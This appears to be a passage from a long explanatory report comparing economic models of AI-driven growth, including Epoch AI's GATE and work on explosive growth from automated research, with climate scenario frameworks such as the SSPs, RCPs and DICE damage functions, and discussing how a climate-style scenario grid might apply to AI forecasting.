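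GATE accounts for the shortage of chips, which Davidson left out, by making rapid expansion more expensive. The cost of adding chips rises faster than the number added, because factories take years to build and specialised equipment is hard to get. With illustrative settings for GATE's formula (a cost exponent of 3, and its other constant set to 1), expanding the world's compute by 10% in a year costs about 10% more per chip than a small order would. Doubling it in a year costs 2.3 times as much per chip, and quadrupling it seven times as much. In GATE, chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year, and total compute is capped by how much heat the Earth can get rid of.

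Even so, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that the planner may invest more than 10% of world output in compute, about 50 times the level at the time. The planner spends before the benefits arrive because it foresees how valuable automation will be. World growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3%.

With default settings, the planner immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. For comparison, the five technology companies' investment of more than $800 billion in 2026 is less than 1% of world output.

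### Turning the frictions on

Users can switch on three frictions that make GATE's forecasts less optimistic, and Epoch AI tested them together. The first makes investors act as if research paid off only a tenth as well as it does, because competitors copy much of what a company learns. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. In the third, workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one.

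The last of these tightens the bottleneck. In the earlier example with ρ = −0.5, unlimited AI workers on half of all tasks raised output eightfold. If the displaced workers sit idle instead of moving to the other half, output can rise only fourfold.

With all three frictions included, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth passes 30% a year around full automation.

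The 12% growth rate depends on how quickly the economy reaches 40% automation, because automating a task raises output only once. Assuming GATE's default bottleneck (ρ = −0.65), no job changes, and labor tasks that earn 60% of income, unlimited AI workers on 40% of tasks could raise output by about 60%, before any extra capital. That would add roughly 10% a year to growth if it took five years, but less than 2% if it took 25. GATE's planner reaches 40% quickly by investing far more than anyone does now, so the 12% depends on investment as well as automation.

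### Would real investors behave like the planner?

The most serious objection to GATE is that its investment figure was wrong by more than a factor of ten, and that this could be checked on the day it came out. One simulation put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why its model predicts far more investment than has occurred. The first is that companies capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less than a planner would. But in the model this hardly changes the initial investment. Adding uncertainty as well lowers it from 24% of world output to 15%, which is still far too high. The second is that investors may be too cautious. About $50 trillion a year goes to labor worldwide, so even a modest chance of automating most of it could justify a huge investment. Investment has risen quickly since 2025, which fits this explanation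 but fits many others equally well. Epoch AI also admits that investors may know something that the model leaves out.

A planner runs GATE's economy, so the model has no wages or interest rates to compare with market ones. The interest rate formula that Chow and colleagues use allows a rough comparison: anyone certain of GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 would want a real return of about 24% on a one-year loan, while the current short-term real rate is below 1%. Epoch AI considers that growth forecast extremely unlikely.

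In a review that Epoch AI commissioned before publication, the economist Ben Golub considered the planner a reasonable starting point, because companies would make the same choices if markets were complete and competitive apart from the spillovers from research. The research friction pushes the model toward too little AI research, but Golub doubted that the world necessarily does too little, because companies also ignore the harm that AI might do and may overinvest when they race for a monopoly. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to the model, which would be easy to add and useful for policy.

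### Fixed tasks, fixed productivity and guessed parameters

Other omissions make GATE's forecast too slow. Productivity outside AI never improves in the model, so AI that discovers better materials or drugs adds nothing to growth. *GATE* explains that including this effect would often make growth accelerate without limit, which the method for solving the planner's problem can't handle. For a similar reason, the model can't include AI that rapidly improves its own algorithms without letting the whole economy grow at absurd rates.

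The treatment of tasks probably pushes the other way. In the model, AI can eventually do any task that doesn't require a robot, and people never invent new kinds of work. Golub thought new tasks deserved more discussion, but he was more concerned that ρ stays constant. Today, an AI system that does routine work may make an experienced lawyer more valuable, but a later one might manage or replace her. If the relationship between AI and human work changes as AI improves, the model's main predictions could change. Golub still recommended publication and thought a leading economics journal might take the paper.

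Nobody has measured ρ for a whole economy in which AI does half the work. With Davidson's −0.5, automating half of all tasks can raise output at most eightfold. The limit falls to 5.8-fold with GATE's −0.65 and 2.8-fold with −2. Epoch AI replies that even much tighter bottlenecks don't usually prevent a large acceleration. That shows the result is robust to ρ, but it doesn't show that the result is robust to the compute needed for full automation or the cost of expanding chip production, and the evidence on those is no better than the evidence on ρ.

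Epoch AI also takes some comfort from being criticised by both sides, since sceptics find GATE too fast and some AI researchers find it too slow. This is a weak defence, because errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are the same size, and nobody knows the size of these. The group's own conclusion is more modest than its simulations. *Explosive Growth from AI*, an earlier Epoch AI review, put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. After building GATE, Epoch AI became somewhat more confident, but it still argues against near-certainty either way.

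### What happens to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and lets AI take over increasingly complex ones. In one scenario, people always have harder work left to do, so full automation never happens. In the others, it happens in about 20 years or about five. *GATE* uses a similar link between computing power and automation, but Korinek and Suh set the pace of automation in advance. Feedback in their model runs through capital and wages but doesn't affect AI progress.

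Wages can rise for a long time and then fall, as they do in the stripped-down formula from Davidson's model. With ten AI workers per person and ρ = −0.5, the wage is 3.5 times its starting level when AI does half of all tasks, because people are scarce in the other half. At 90% automation, it is only 1.15 times that level. At full automation, it returns to its starting level because one more person adds no more output than one more AI worker does. Korinek and Suh include capital, and in their model wages collapse when automation grows faster than capital. If work can always become more complex, wages may keep rising forever.

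A forecast that takes wages from an ordinary baseline could therefore set them too low in the early stages of automation and too high at the end.

### When does the loop run away?

Almost every technology has some feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more chips or people from outside. It uses "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical extreme, where abilities become infinite in a finite time. No real system could do that, but the mathematics shows when progress would keep accelerating until it hit some physical limit.

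Full automation by itself doesn't produce an explosion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that it would speed up growth dramatically if machines could make more machines, but growth could still settle at a steady rate. A technical note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) explains why that rate depends on investment. If each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and people reinvest 30% of output, each dollar of machines adds 15 cents of new machines a year. If machines wear out at 10% a year, the economy grows by 5% a year. Reinvesting 70% would raise growth to 25%. If machines wore out at 30% a year, as AI chips do in GATE, people would have to reinvest 60% of output to keep the economy from shrinking.

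For growth to keep accelerating, research has to be part of the feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition for explosive growth in an economy with several kinds of research that help one another. Two loops push growth up. In the technological loop, better AI does better research, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

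A simplified version with one kind of research makes the condition concrete. Take the equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues use, with total research effort R in place of experiment compute:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ ÷ A^β

A is now the efficiency of algorithms. If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the research the same chips can do, so R is A multiplied by the number of chips. With a fixed number of chips, growth speeds up whenever λ is greater than β. Davidson's 2023 estimate, based on shaky data, put λ/β at about 1.25. At that value, each doubling of accumulated research more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms, and software alone is enough for an explosion.

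But research also needs chips for experiments. If half of research effort depends on experiments that better algorithms don't speed up, the technological loop is half as strong, at 0.625. That is below 1, so progress slows down. The economic loop can make up the difference if each doubling of A earns enough to expand the stock of chips by more than 23%. The total then passes 1 and growth accelerates again. (The threshold comes from 1.25 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1, and 2^0.3 is 1.23.) Someone who modelled only AI research would predict that progress keeps slowing, and someone who modelled the economy with research held fixed would miss most of the effect.

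Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, starting with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, and growth became infinite within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Full automation of software research is a demanding condition, though. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them.

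*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions how such models count researchers. If research effort is just the number of AI workers times their efficiency, then enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which is hard to believe. The paper instead separates *efficiency*, or how much research each chip does on the tasks AI can handle, from *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can handle at all. Running the same AI on fewer chips improves only efficiency. This distinction weakens the simple condition above, which treats a doubling in efficiency as a doubling of researchers. But the paper also states its own version of the condition in terms of growth rates that forecasters can measure.

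## What do climate scenarios hold fixed on purpose?

Davidson and Epoch AI each tried to fit AI and the economy into one model. Climate researchers have usually divided the work between groups of specialists, who agree in advance on the numbers they will share. Their reference economies leave out two large effects, new climate policy and the damage from warming. The researchers state these omissions openly and had reasons for them.

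### From storylines to a grid

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), published in 2000, contained 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, none of which included new climate policy. The scenarios fall into four families. For example, the A2 family describes a fragmented world, the B1 family describes a sustainable one, and the A1 family includes a rich world that runs on fossil fuels, called A1FI.

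Researchers used SRES in sequence. Energy modellers wrote the emissions scenarios, climate modellers calculated the warming, and then other researchers studied the effects on harvests or flooding. Because each group had to wait for the one before, the original population and income figures were out of date by the time the last group finished.

In 2006 researchers began work on a replacement that would let the groups work at the same time. They started in the middle of the chain, with *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers. A forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre (W/m²) means that these drivers add 4.5 watts of heating to an average square metre of the planet, before it warms up and radiates more heat away. For carbon dioxide, a standard approximation is

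forcing ≈ 5.35 × ln(concentration ÷ 278)

where 278 parts per million (ppm) is the concentration before industrialisation. Researchers convert other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect.

The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are four standard paths of greenhouse gas concentration, named after their forcing in 2100:

| Pathway | CO₂-equivalent in 2100 | Forcing at the end of the century |
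|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 1,350 ppm | Rising |
| RCP6.0 | 850 ppm | Stabilising |
| RCP4.5 | 650 ppm | Stabilising |
| RCP2.6 | 450 ppm | Declining |

Each path came from an economic model with its own assumptions about population and growth, but climate modellers needed only the greenhouse gas concentrations, air pollutants and land use. So they could start their simulations while other researchers were still working out which societies might produce those concentrations.

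Those societies became the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Their designers chose them to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate.

| Pathway | Society | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Similar SRES scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainable development | Easier | Easier | B1 |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | Medium | Medium | B2 |
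| SSP3 | Rivalry between regions | Harder | Harder | A2 |
| SSP4 | Deep inequality | Easier | Harder | None |
| SSP5 | Growth on fossil fuels | Harder | Easier | A1FI |

Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, arrange the two sets in a grid, with societies as the columns and forcing levels as the rows. They call each row or column a *pathway*, because it describes only part of the future, and each cell a *scenario*. A researcher can read down a column to compare different amounts of warming in the same society, or along a row to see how the same warming would affect different societies.

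### One cell, from story to forcing

One example is the cell that combines SSP5 with a forcing of about 8.5. People in this world trust competitive markets, invest heavily in health and education, and burn plentiful fossil fuels to support lives that use a lot of energy. Experts first turned this story into tables of model settings, such as large coal reserves and slow improvement in renewable energy.

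Economists then turned it into GDP. Dellink, in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, describes the growth model that the OECD used for this. Each country gradually catches up with a technological frontier, which itself keeps moving. In SSP5 the frontier moves fastest and countries catch up fastest. World output rises from $67 trillion in 2010 to $360 trillion in 2050 and $1,000 trillion in 2100, adjusted for inflation and differences in price levels. (An early version of the projections had more than $1,200 trillion.)

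Kriegler, Bauer and colleagues (2017), in *Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)*, fed these figures into an integrated assessment model of the economy, energy and land use. GDP is technically endogenous in their model, but they adjusted the productivity of labor until the model reproduced the OECD's projections. Energy use roughly triples, to 1,170 exajoules a year. Oil production peaks in 2050 and gas in 2070, and coal then takes over, partly as a raw material for liquid fuel. Greenhouse gas emissions also triple, from 50 billion to about 150 billion tonnes a year. The arithmetic behind this is

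emissions = GDP × energy per dollar × emissions per unit of energy

GDP rises fifteenfold, energy use per dollar of GDP falls to a fifth, and emissions per unit of energy hardly change, so emissions triple (15 × 1/5 × 1 = 3).

Finally, a simple climate model converts the emissions into a forcing of 8.7 W/m² in 2100 and warming of about 5°C since preindustrial times. In this calculation, each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m² and eventually warms the planet by 3°C, so a forcing of 8.7 W/m² would lead to roughly 7°C once the oceans had finished warming.

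Three other modelling teams used the same story and got emissions of 125 billion tonnes or more. Researchers chose Kriegler and colleagues' version as the "marker", the one they recommend to people who can use only one. A marker need not be the middle estimate, and this one is at the top of the emissions range.

### Adding policy as a separate layer

Modellers reach a lower row of the grid by keeping the society the same and adding climate policy. Besides the size of the cut, they have to specify which countries join, when they join and whether the policy covers farming and forests. *Shared policy assumptions* are standard choices for these details. In SSP1, countries cooperate fully from 2020. In SSP5, they move to a single global carbon price between 2020 and 2040. In SSP3, some poorer countries don't join until 2050.

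Kriegler and colleagues put their SSP5 world through the policies needed to reach 2.6 W/m²:

| SSP5, around 2100 | No new climate policy | Held to 2.6 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions, billion tonnes a year | About 150 | −11 |
| Land for energy crops, million hectares | 15 | 920 |
| Share of GDP spent on food | Below 1% | 2–3% |
| Warming since preindustrial times | 5°C | 2°C |
| Damage from warming to GDP | Left out | Left out |

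The policy assumptions in these scenarios depend partly on the society they are applied to. Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas*, chose policy assumptions that would reinforce how easy or hard it is for each society to cut emissions. In the marker scenarios, the average carbon price needed to reach 2.6 W/m² is about $9 a tonne in SSP1 and $25 in SSP5. Part of this gap comes from SSP5's high energy demand and part from its slower cooperation, but we can't tell from the two prices alone how much each contributes.

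None of the models could reach 2.6 W/m² from SSP3. Riahi and colleagues read this as a sign of higher risk, since a real society might find options that the models lack, or fail for political reasons that the models leave out.

### Why leave out policy and damage?

Van Vuuren and colleagues define the SSPs as what would happen without new climate policy or any influence from future climate change. They call this separation a "methodological choice" that makes the SSPs easier to use in analysis. Dellink likewise acknowledges that the GDP figures "ignore the feedbacks from such environmental impacts to the economy".

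The main practical reason for leaving climate damage out of the SSPs was to let researchers work in parallel. If the SSPs had included it, the economists would have needed the climate modellers' results before they could finish their projections, and the groups would again have had to work in sequence. The economists would also have had to agree on how much damage each degree of warming does, which is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

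Leaving climate damage out of the reference also helps researchers measure it. Suppose a researcher estimates that 5°C of warming would reduce output by 10%. Starting from SSP5's $1,000 trillion, she gets $900 trillion. If the reference already included that loss and she didn't know it, she would subtract it twice and get $810 trillion. Leaving out new climate policy lets researchers measure the cost of a policy in the same way.

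The SSPs include many policies other than climate policies. Van Vuuren and colleagues separate the two kinds mainly by purpose, so a coal tax meant to clean up city air belongs to the SSP, while the same tax meant to slow warming belongs to the policy layer. Policymakers often have both aims, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

The designers meant the reference to be a starting point. Van Vuuren and colleagues expected both policy and climate change to alter GDP in a complete scenario. But the SSP scenarios that modellers published in 2017 added policy and left climate damage for later work.

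### What the design costs

Each Shared Socioeconomic Pathway (SSP) assumes the same economic growth no matter how much the climate warms. In the 5°C version of SSP5, income per person in the Middle East and Africa rises 28-fold by 2100, to about $120,000 a year. That is the fastest growth of any region, even though the region includes some of the world's hottest countries.

A scenario that includes only some of the economic effects can also mislead. In Kriegler and colleagues' model, cutting emissions costs money but avoiding 5°C of warming brings no benefit, so the world with less warming is poorer. They warn that their cost figures leave out the harm avoided, but anyone who downloads the two GDP series and compares them could conclude that climate policy only makes people poorer.

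Leaving out climate damage distorts the forcing figures much less than the output figures. Suppose the damage cut output and emissions by 10%, and crudely take 10% off all the greenhouse gas added since preindustrial times. The concentration in RCP8.5 falls from 1,350 to about 1,243 ppm, and the forcing formula gives 8.0 instead of 8.45 W/m², about a sixth of the way to the next row of the grid. The lost output is $100 trillion a year, more than the whole world produced in 2010. So a climate modeller can safely ignore damage of this size, but someone studying poverty can't. If the damage were 40%, the forcing would fall to about 6.4, and the climate modeller couldn't ignore it either. Estimating the likely damage requires models that include it.

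Because researchers develop the rows and columns separately, they can also combine pairs that don't belong together. Riahi and colleagues found that only SSP5 reaches 8.5 W/m² without climate policy, so the hottest world is also a rich one that can afford to adapt. Someone studying extreme heat in a poor, divided world would want SSP3, whose marker reaches only 7.2. Before the modellers had these results, van Vuuren and Carter (2014), in *Climate and socio-economic scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, had suggested matching the A2 scenarios of SRES to exactly that pair, SSP3 with RCP8.5. (Whether 8.5 is a likely outcome for any society is a separate dispute.)

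Besides leaving out climate damage, the growth projections show poorer countries steadily catching up with richer ones and never suffering a major collapse in growth. Buhaug and Vestby (2019) object in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* that this doesn't match the history of the developing world.

In 2020 some of the framework's designers reviewed its first decade. They counted more than 1,370 analyses that used the SSPs, over 780 of which used the GDP figures, and concluded that the framework was largely meeting immediate needs. But they accepted that people outside research often find a future with no climate policy and no climate damage unrealistic, which makes it hard to use in policy discussions. Some research also needs a different baseline. For example, a study of whether climate change causes wars may need one in which climate change has already caused food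 and water shortages.

They recommended keeping the original reference scenarios and adding new ones that include current policies and climate impacts, clearly labelled so that nobody counts the damage twice. Two years later, organisers of sessions at a large meeting of scenario researchers came to a similar view, according to IIASA's *Forum on Scenarios for Climate and Societal Futures* (2022). In their view, the framework had done what it was designed to do, and its limits were "becoming more apparent".

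### What could play the part of forcing for AI?

The SSPs hold AI fixed too. Even in SSP5, the world economy grows by about 3% a year on average, the rate Cotra assumed for the US. At 30% a year, the growth rate in her definition of transformative AI, SSP5's fifteenfold growth would take a little over ten years instead of ninety. The 2020 reviewers listed unexpectedly rapid AI innovation among the disruptions that the SSPs may under-represent.

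To build a similar grid for AI, forecasters would need a quantity that technical researchers and economists could agree on in advance. Economists would work out which societies could produce it, and technical researchers would work out what AI could do with it. Effective compute is the obvious candidate. It depends partly on spending and chip prices, which economists study, and in both Davidson's model and GATE it determines how many tasks AI can do. Each row of the grid might be a different size for the largest training run of 2040 (10³² FLOP, 10³⁴ FLOP and so on), and each column a different society.

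Forcing works well as the quantity to hold fixed partly because global warming depends little on how a society reaches a given level of forcing. The scenario behind the original RCP8.5 had 12.4 billion people in 2100, while SSP5 reaches about the same forcing with 7.4 billion much richer people. A climate model gives similar global warming for both, although local effects can differ because land use and air pollution differ.

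Effective compute fails here, because the size of the largest training run doesn't show how many copies of the AI people can run. Two worlds could train the same system, which can do half of all tasks. In one, the training run uses 10% of the world's AI chips, and there are enough chips to run one AI worker per person. In the other, the same run uses 1% of the chips, so there are enough to run ten AI workers per person. By the simplified formula from Davidson's model, output doubles in the first world and grows to 4.6 times its original level in the second.

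The effects of the shared quantity are also far less certain for AI. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would probably cause between 2.5°C and 4°C of long-run warming, a range of less than a factor of two. Davidson's range for the compute gap between partial and full automation runs from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold. Two teams could therefore agree on a row of the grid and still expect very different effects from it.

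Effective compute is also a less stable unit than the watt per square metre, which will mean the same thing in 2100 as it does now. Effective compute measures progress against the algorithms of some base year. If a new algorithm lets AI do something that the old ones could not have done with any amount of computing power, that improvement can't be converted into an amount of effective compute.

The most serious difficulty is that AI's feedback may be too strong for this kind of grid. The grid works for climate if climate damage to the economy moves a scenario only a small part of the way to the next row. In the earlier twenty-year example, AI's effects on research and the economy added 1.9 orders of magnitude to effective compute. If the rows followed the medians of Cotra's three horizon anchors, they would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude apart, so the feedback would move a scenario three-quarters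 of the way to the next row. Over two years, the feedback added only 0.15 orders of magnitude, or about 6% of the distance between rows. Effective compute could therefore serve as a shared input for short forecasts, but those are the forecasts for which it matters least that researchers work separately.

GATE's automation module passes on two numbers, the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers. Doing the same would fix part of this, because together the numbers would distinguish the two worlds in the example. But the number of digital workers depends on how many chips people buy, which depends on how useful AI already is, so technical researchers couldn't forecast it without help from economists. Researchers can measure METR's time horizon on real systems, but it doesn't show what the AI costs to run or how many copies there are.

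When climate modellers hold SSP5 to 2.6 W/m², they have to specify the carbon price that keeps it there. Economists could do the same for a fixed path of effective compute, even though that quantity is imperfect. If AI on that path would make the economy rich enough to buy ten times as much compute, they would have to specify what prevents that, such as a shortage of chip factories or a legal limit on training runs.

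An AI grid would also have to move much faster than the climate one, which took eleven years from the start of planning in 2006 to the main SSP papers in 2017. Even then, working in parallel didn't fully synchronize the research groups. Pirani, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2024), in *Scenarios in IPCC assessments*, report that in the latest IPCC assessments the physical scientists used a new generation of climate simulations, while the studies of impacts still relied almost entirely on the previous one. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of research tasks in seven months, so economists who worked from AI projections even one year old could be describing AI that is already out of date.

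## What happened when climate models put the feedbacks back in?

The SSPs leave out climate damage so that research groups can work in parallel, but economists have had models that include it since the early 1990s. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, built by William Nordhaus of Yale, who later shared a Nobel prize for this line of work. Its calculations are simple enough to follow by hand.

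### The loop in DICE

DICE treats the world as one economy that makes a single product, and it moves forward in steps of five years. Each step works like this:

1. Workers and machines produce output. People consume part of it and invest the rest in more machines.
2. Production emits greenhouse gases. Emissions per dollar of output fall by about 1.5% a year at first.
3. The gases build up in the air and warm the planet.
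4. Warming destroys a share of output, which leaves less to consume and invest.

The next step then starts with fewer machines than it otherwise would have. As in GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest, but this one also decides how far to cut emissions.

Step 4 needs a *damage function*, a formula that turns warming into lost output. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, use

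share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

where T is the warming since preindustrial times in °C. At 3°C the loss is 0.003467 × 9 = 0.0312, or 3.12% of output. Of this, 1.62 points come from a review of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points in the climate. The last 0.5 points are a judgement about harms that nobody has measured reliably. So a sixth of the total is openly a guess, and the studies behind the largest part generally omit extreme weather and social unrest.

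At 6°C of warming, the formula gives a loss of 12.5% of output. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on using it at such high temperatures, because they fitted it to estimates for warming of 1 to 4°C. Extrapolated further, the formula puts the loss at half of output only when warming reaches 12°C.

With damage this mild, the loop has little effect on emissions. If warming stays at 3°C and people always invest the same share of their income, they eventually own 4.4% fewer machines than they would without the damage, and both output before damage and emissions are 1.3% lower. A modeller who calculated emissions from a fixed GDP path would overestimate them by about 1%.

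### Losing output or losing growth

In standard DICE, warming reduces each year's output but not productivity growth. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has twenty unusually hot years in a row, and each reduces its output by 3%. If each loss lasts only for that year, the country ends the period 3% poorer than it would have been. If the losses are permanent, it ends 46% poorer (0.97²⁰ = 0.54). Economists call temporary losses *level* damage and permanent losses *growth* damage.

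The same distinction matters for AI. In Acemoglu's forecast, AI makes some tasks cheaper once, which raises the level of productivity. AI that does research could raise the growth rate of productivity.

In 2015 Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz of Stanford changed DICE so that warming could slow growth. They estimated the *social cost of carbon*, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, at $220 a tonne, against the US government's $37 (Stanford News, *Estimated social cost of climate change not accurate, Stanford scientists say*, 2015). The gap doesn't isolate the effect of slower growth, because the government's figure averaged three models, and Moore and Diaz also split the world into rich and poor regions and allowed for adaptation. They found the worst effects in poor countries. The best policy depends heavily on whether those countries become less vulnerable as they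 get richer, which is unsettled. If they do, it could be best to delay some emissions cuts until they have developed further.

Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the formula for total damage and moving part of the loss from output to either productivity or the stock of machines and buildings. Either change carries the loss into later years. They then tried steeper damage functions.

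| Version of DICE | Consumption per person in 2205, compared with 2005 | Best carbon price in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | More than 15 times | $12 |
| Part of damage falls on capital | 13.3 times | $21 |
| Part of damage falls on productivity | 11.4 times | $32 |
| Capital, with half of output lost at 6°C | 8.3 times | $25 |
| Productivity, with half of output lost at 6°C | 5.8 times | $36 |
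| Capital, with half of output lost at 4°C | About today's level or below | $49 |
| Productivity, with half of output lost at 4°C | About today's level or below | $64 |

Moving the damage nearly doubles or triples the best carbon price, but people in 2205 are still far richer than today. The steeper damage functions reduce future living standards much more, but they are assumptions. The Earth was last 3°C warmer than before industrialisation about three million years ago, so nobody has data on how a modern economy copes with 4°C. Dietz and Stern argue that losing half of output at 4°C is no less plausible than losing 4%, as the standard function of the time implied. The UK's budget watchdog found an average loss of 4.2% at 4°C in the papers it reviewed. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* cites that figure as a sign of how badly economists have modelled the problem. Estimates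 of the loss at 4°C therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

Carbon dioxide reaches nearly 800 ppm by 2100 in all of Dietz and Stern's runs without climate policy. Climate damage reduces emissions, but too late to change the concentration much this century.

### When damage cuts emissions

*Economic carbon cycle feedbacks may offset additional warming from natural feedbacks* (Woodard, Davis and Randerson, 2019) splits emissions into population, GDP per person, energy per dollar of GDP and carbon per unit of energy, and estimates how warming would change each. In a high-forcing scenario, economic losses from warming reduce fossil fuel emissions by 13% over this century and leave carbon dioxide more than 100 ppm lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be.

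By the forcing formula, 100 ppm less carbon dioxide in a world that hot lowers forcing by roughly half a watt per square metre, about a fifth of the way from the 8.5 row of the scenario grid to the 6.0 row. That effect would be worth including on its own, but forests and oceans also absorb less carbon dioxide as the world warms. Woodard and colleagues found that this natural feedback raises the concentration by about as much as the economic one lowers it, so the two nearly cancel.

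A modeller who added only one of the two feedbacks would have ended up further from the result with both than one who added neither. Davidson's takeoff model had the same problem when he added frictions without automation.

Even when it offsets warming, the economic feedback is no comfort to anyone, because emissions fall only to the extent that people are poorer.

### A damage estimate retracted after central banks had adopted it

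In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used economic data for regions within countries, included rainfall and daily temperature swings as well as average temperature, and estimated how long each shock drags on growth. They concluded that the world would be 19% poorer by mid-century than without further climate change.

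The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to risk. Seven months after the study came out, NGFS (2024) adopted its damage function. Estimated losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world GDP, depending on the scenario, to 7–15%. Most of the increase in damage from gradual warming came from letting shocks persist for up to ten years. Losses that last ten years would leave the hot country in the example 26% poorer (0.97¹⁰ = 0.74), about halfway between the results for level and growth damage.

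Two critiques appeared in August 2025. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang traced much of the result to Uzbekistan. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's figures for 1995–1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The series then jumped in 2000, when a different source took over. For example, a region that produced 100 in both years might appear to grow by 150%, from 40 in 1999 to 100 in 2000. A few such points can distort a statistical estimate for the whole world. The original study put the loss by 2100 at 62%, about three times earlier estimates, but without Uzbekistan its estimate was in line with them, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

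Christof Schötz, also at the Potsdam Institute, raised a different problem. If ten provinces go through the same national recession, a researcher who counts them as ten independent observations will be too confident. Schötz argued that correcting for this properly would make the results statistically insignificant.

When Kotz and colleagues revised their analysis, the estimated mid-century loss fell only from 19% to 17%, but its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz replied that they had allowed for links between neighbouring regions but not between distant regions in the same economic zone. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so Kotz and colleagues retracted the study on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version.

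The revised figure may be about right, and NGFS had warned users that the estimates were very uncertain. But it had rebuilt a widely used set of scenarios around one new study whose results were far higher than most earlier ones. Barrage and Nordhaus instead combined many studies, so an error in any one of them affects their figure less, though the figure could still be too low if the literature as a whole understates the harm.

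On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when applying the scenarios. Nearly all the figures on the shift to clean energy were unaffected, because NGFS calculates the effects of that shift separately from climate damage. The exception was an "integrated run", in which climate damage feeds back into the energy transition. Feedbacks make a model more complete, but they also carry an error in one part into the others. In the same way, one shaky estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find could distort an entire AI forecast. NGFS has promised a new method for its next scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and has set up an independent scientific committee to advise on them.

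### Cheap solar panels

The feedback modellers missed most badly was in technology. As people buy more solar panels, manufacturers learn more about making them, and the panels get cheaper.

DICE has no such effect. Its planner can replace all fossil fuels with a clean "backstop" technology, whose price in 2050 Barrage and Nordhaus put at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. The price falls by 1% a year until 2050 and by 0.1% a year afterwards, about 30% in total between 2020 and 2100, however much clean energy anyone builds. They count technological change that responds to the economy among DICE's most important omissions.

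More detailed energy models did better than this, but they still underestimated the fall in costs. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected nearly 3,000 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year, or 80%.

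A common rule of thumb is that the cost of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. This implies that 1% more production lowers the cost by about 0.32%. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that people buy 2% more when the cost falls by 1%. Then each extra 1% of production leads to another 0.64%, which leads to another 0.41%, and so on. These increases add up to 1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8%, so a subsidy that at first adds 10% to production ends up adding about 28%.

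Production and research both grew quickly over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in cost came from deployment. But the feedback between deployment and cost is the climate feedback most like the one in AI research, because it reinforces itself. Models that held the pace of technology fixed underestimated solar power, just as Cotra's forecast would be too late if AI speeds up research.

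### Adding AI to DICE

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add an AI sector to the climate-economy model DICE. Investment in that sector speeds up productivity growth and automates work, which raises capital's share of income. Machines in the AI sector emit more per dollar than other machines. But AI also makes the rest of the economy less carbon-intensive at no extra cost, and it helps people adapt to climate change, for instance through better flood warnings. Adaptation can eventually cut the loss from 3°C of warming from 3.12% of output to 1.81%.

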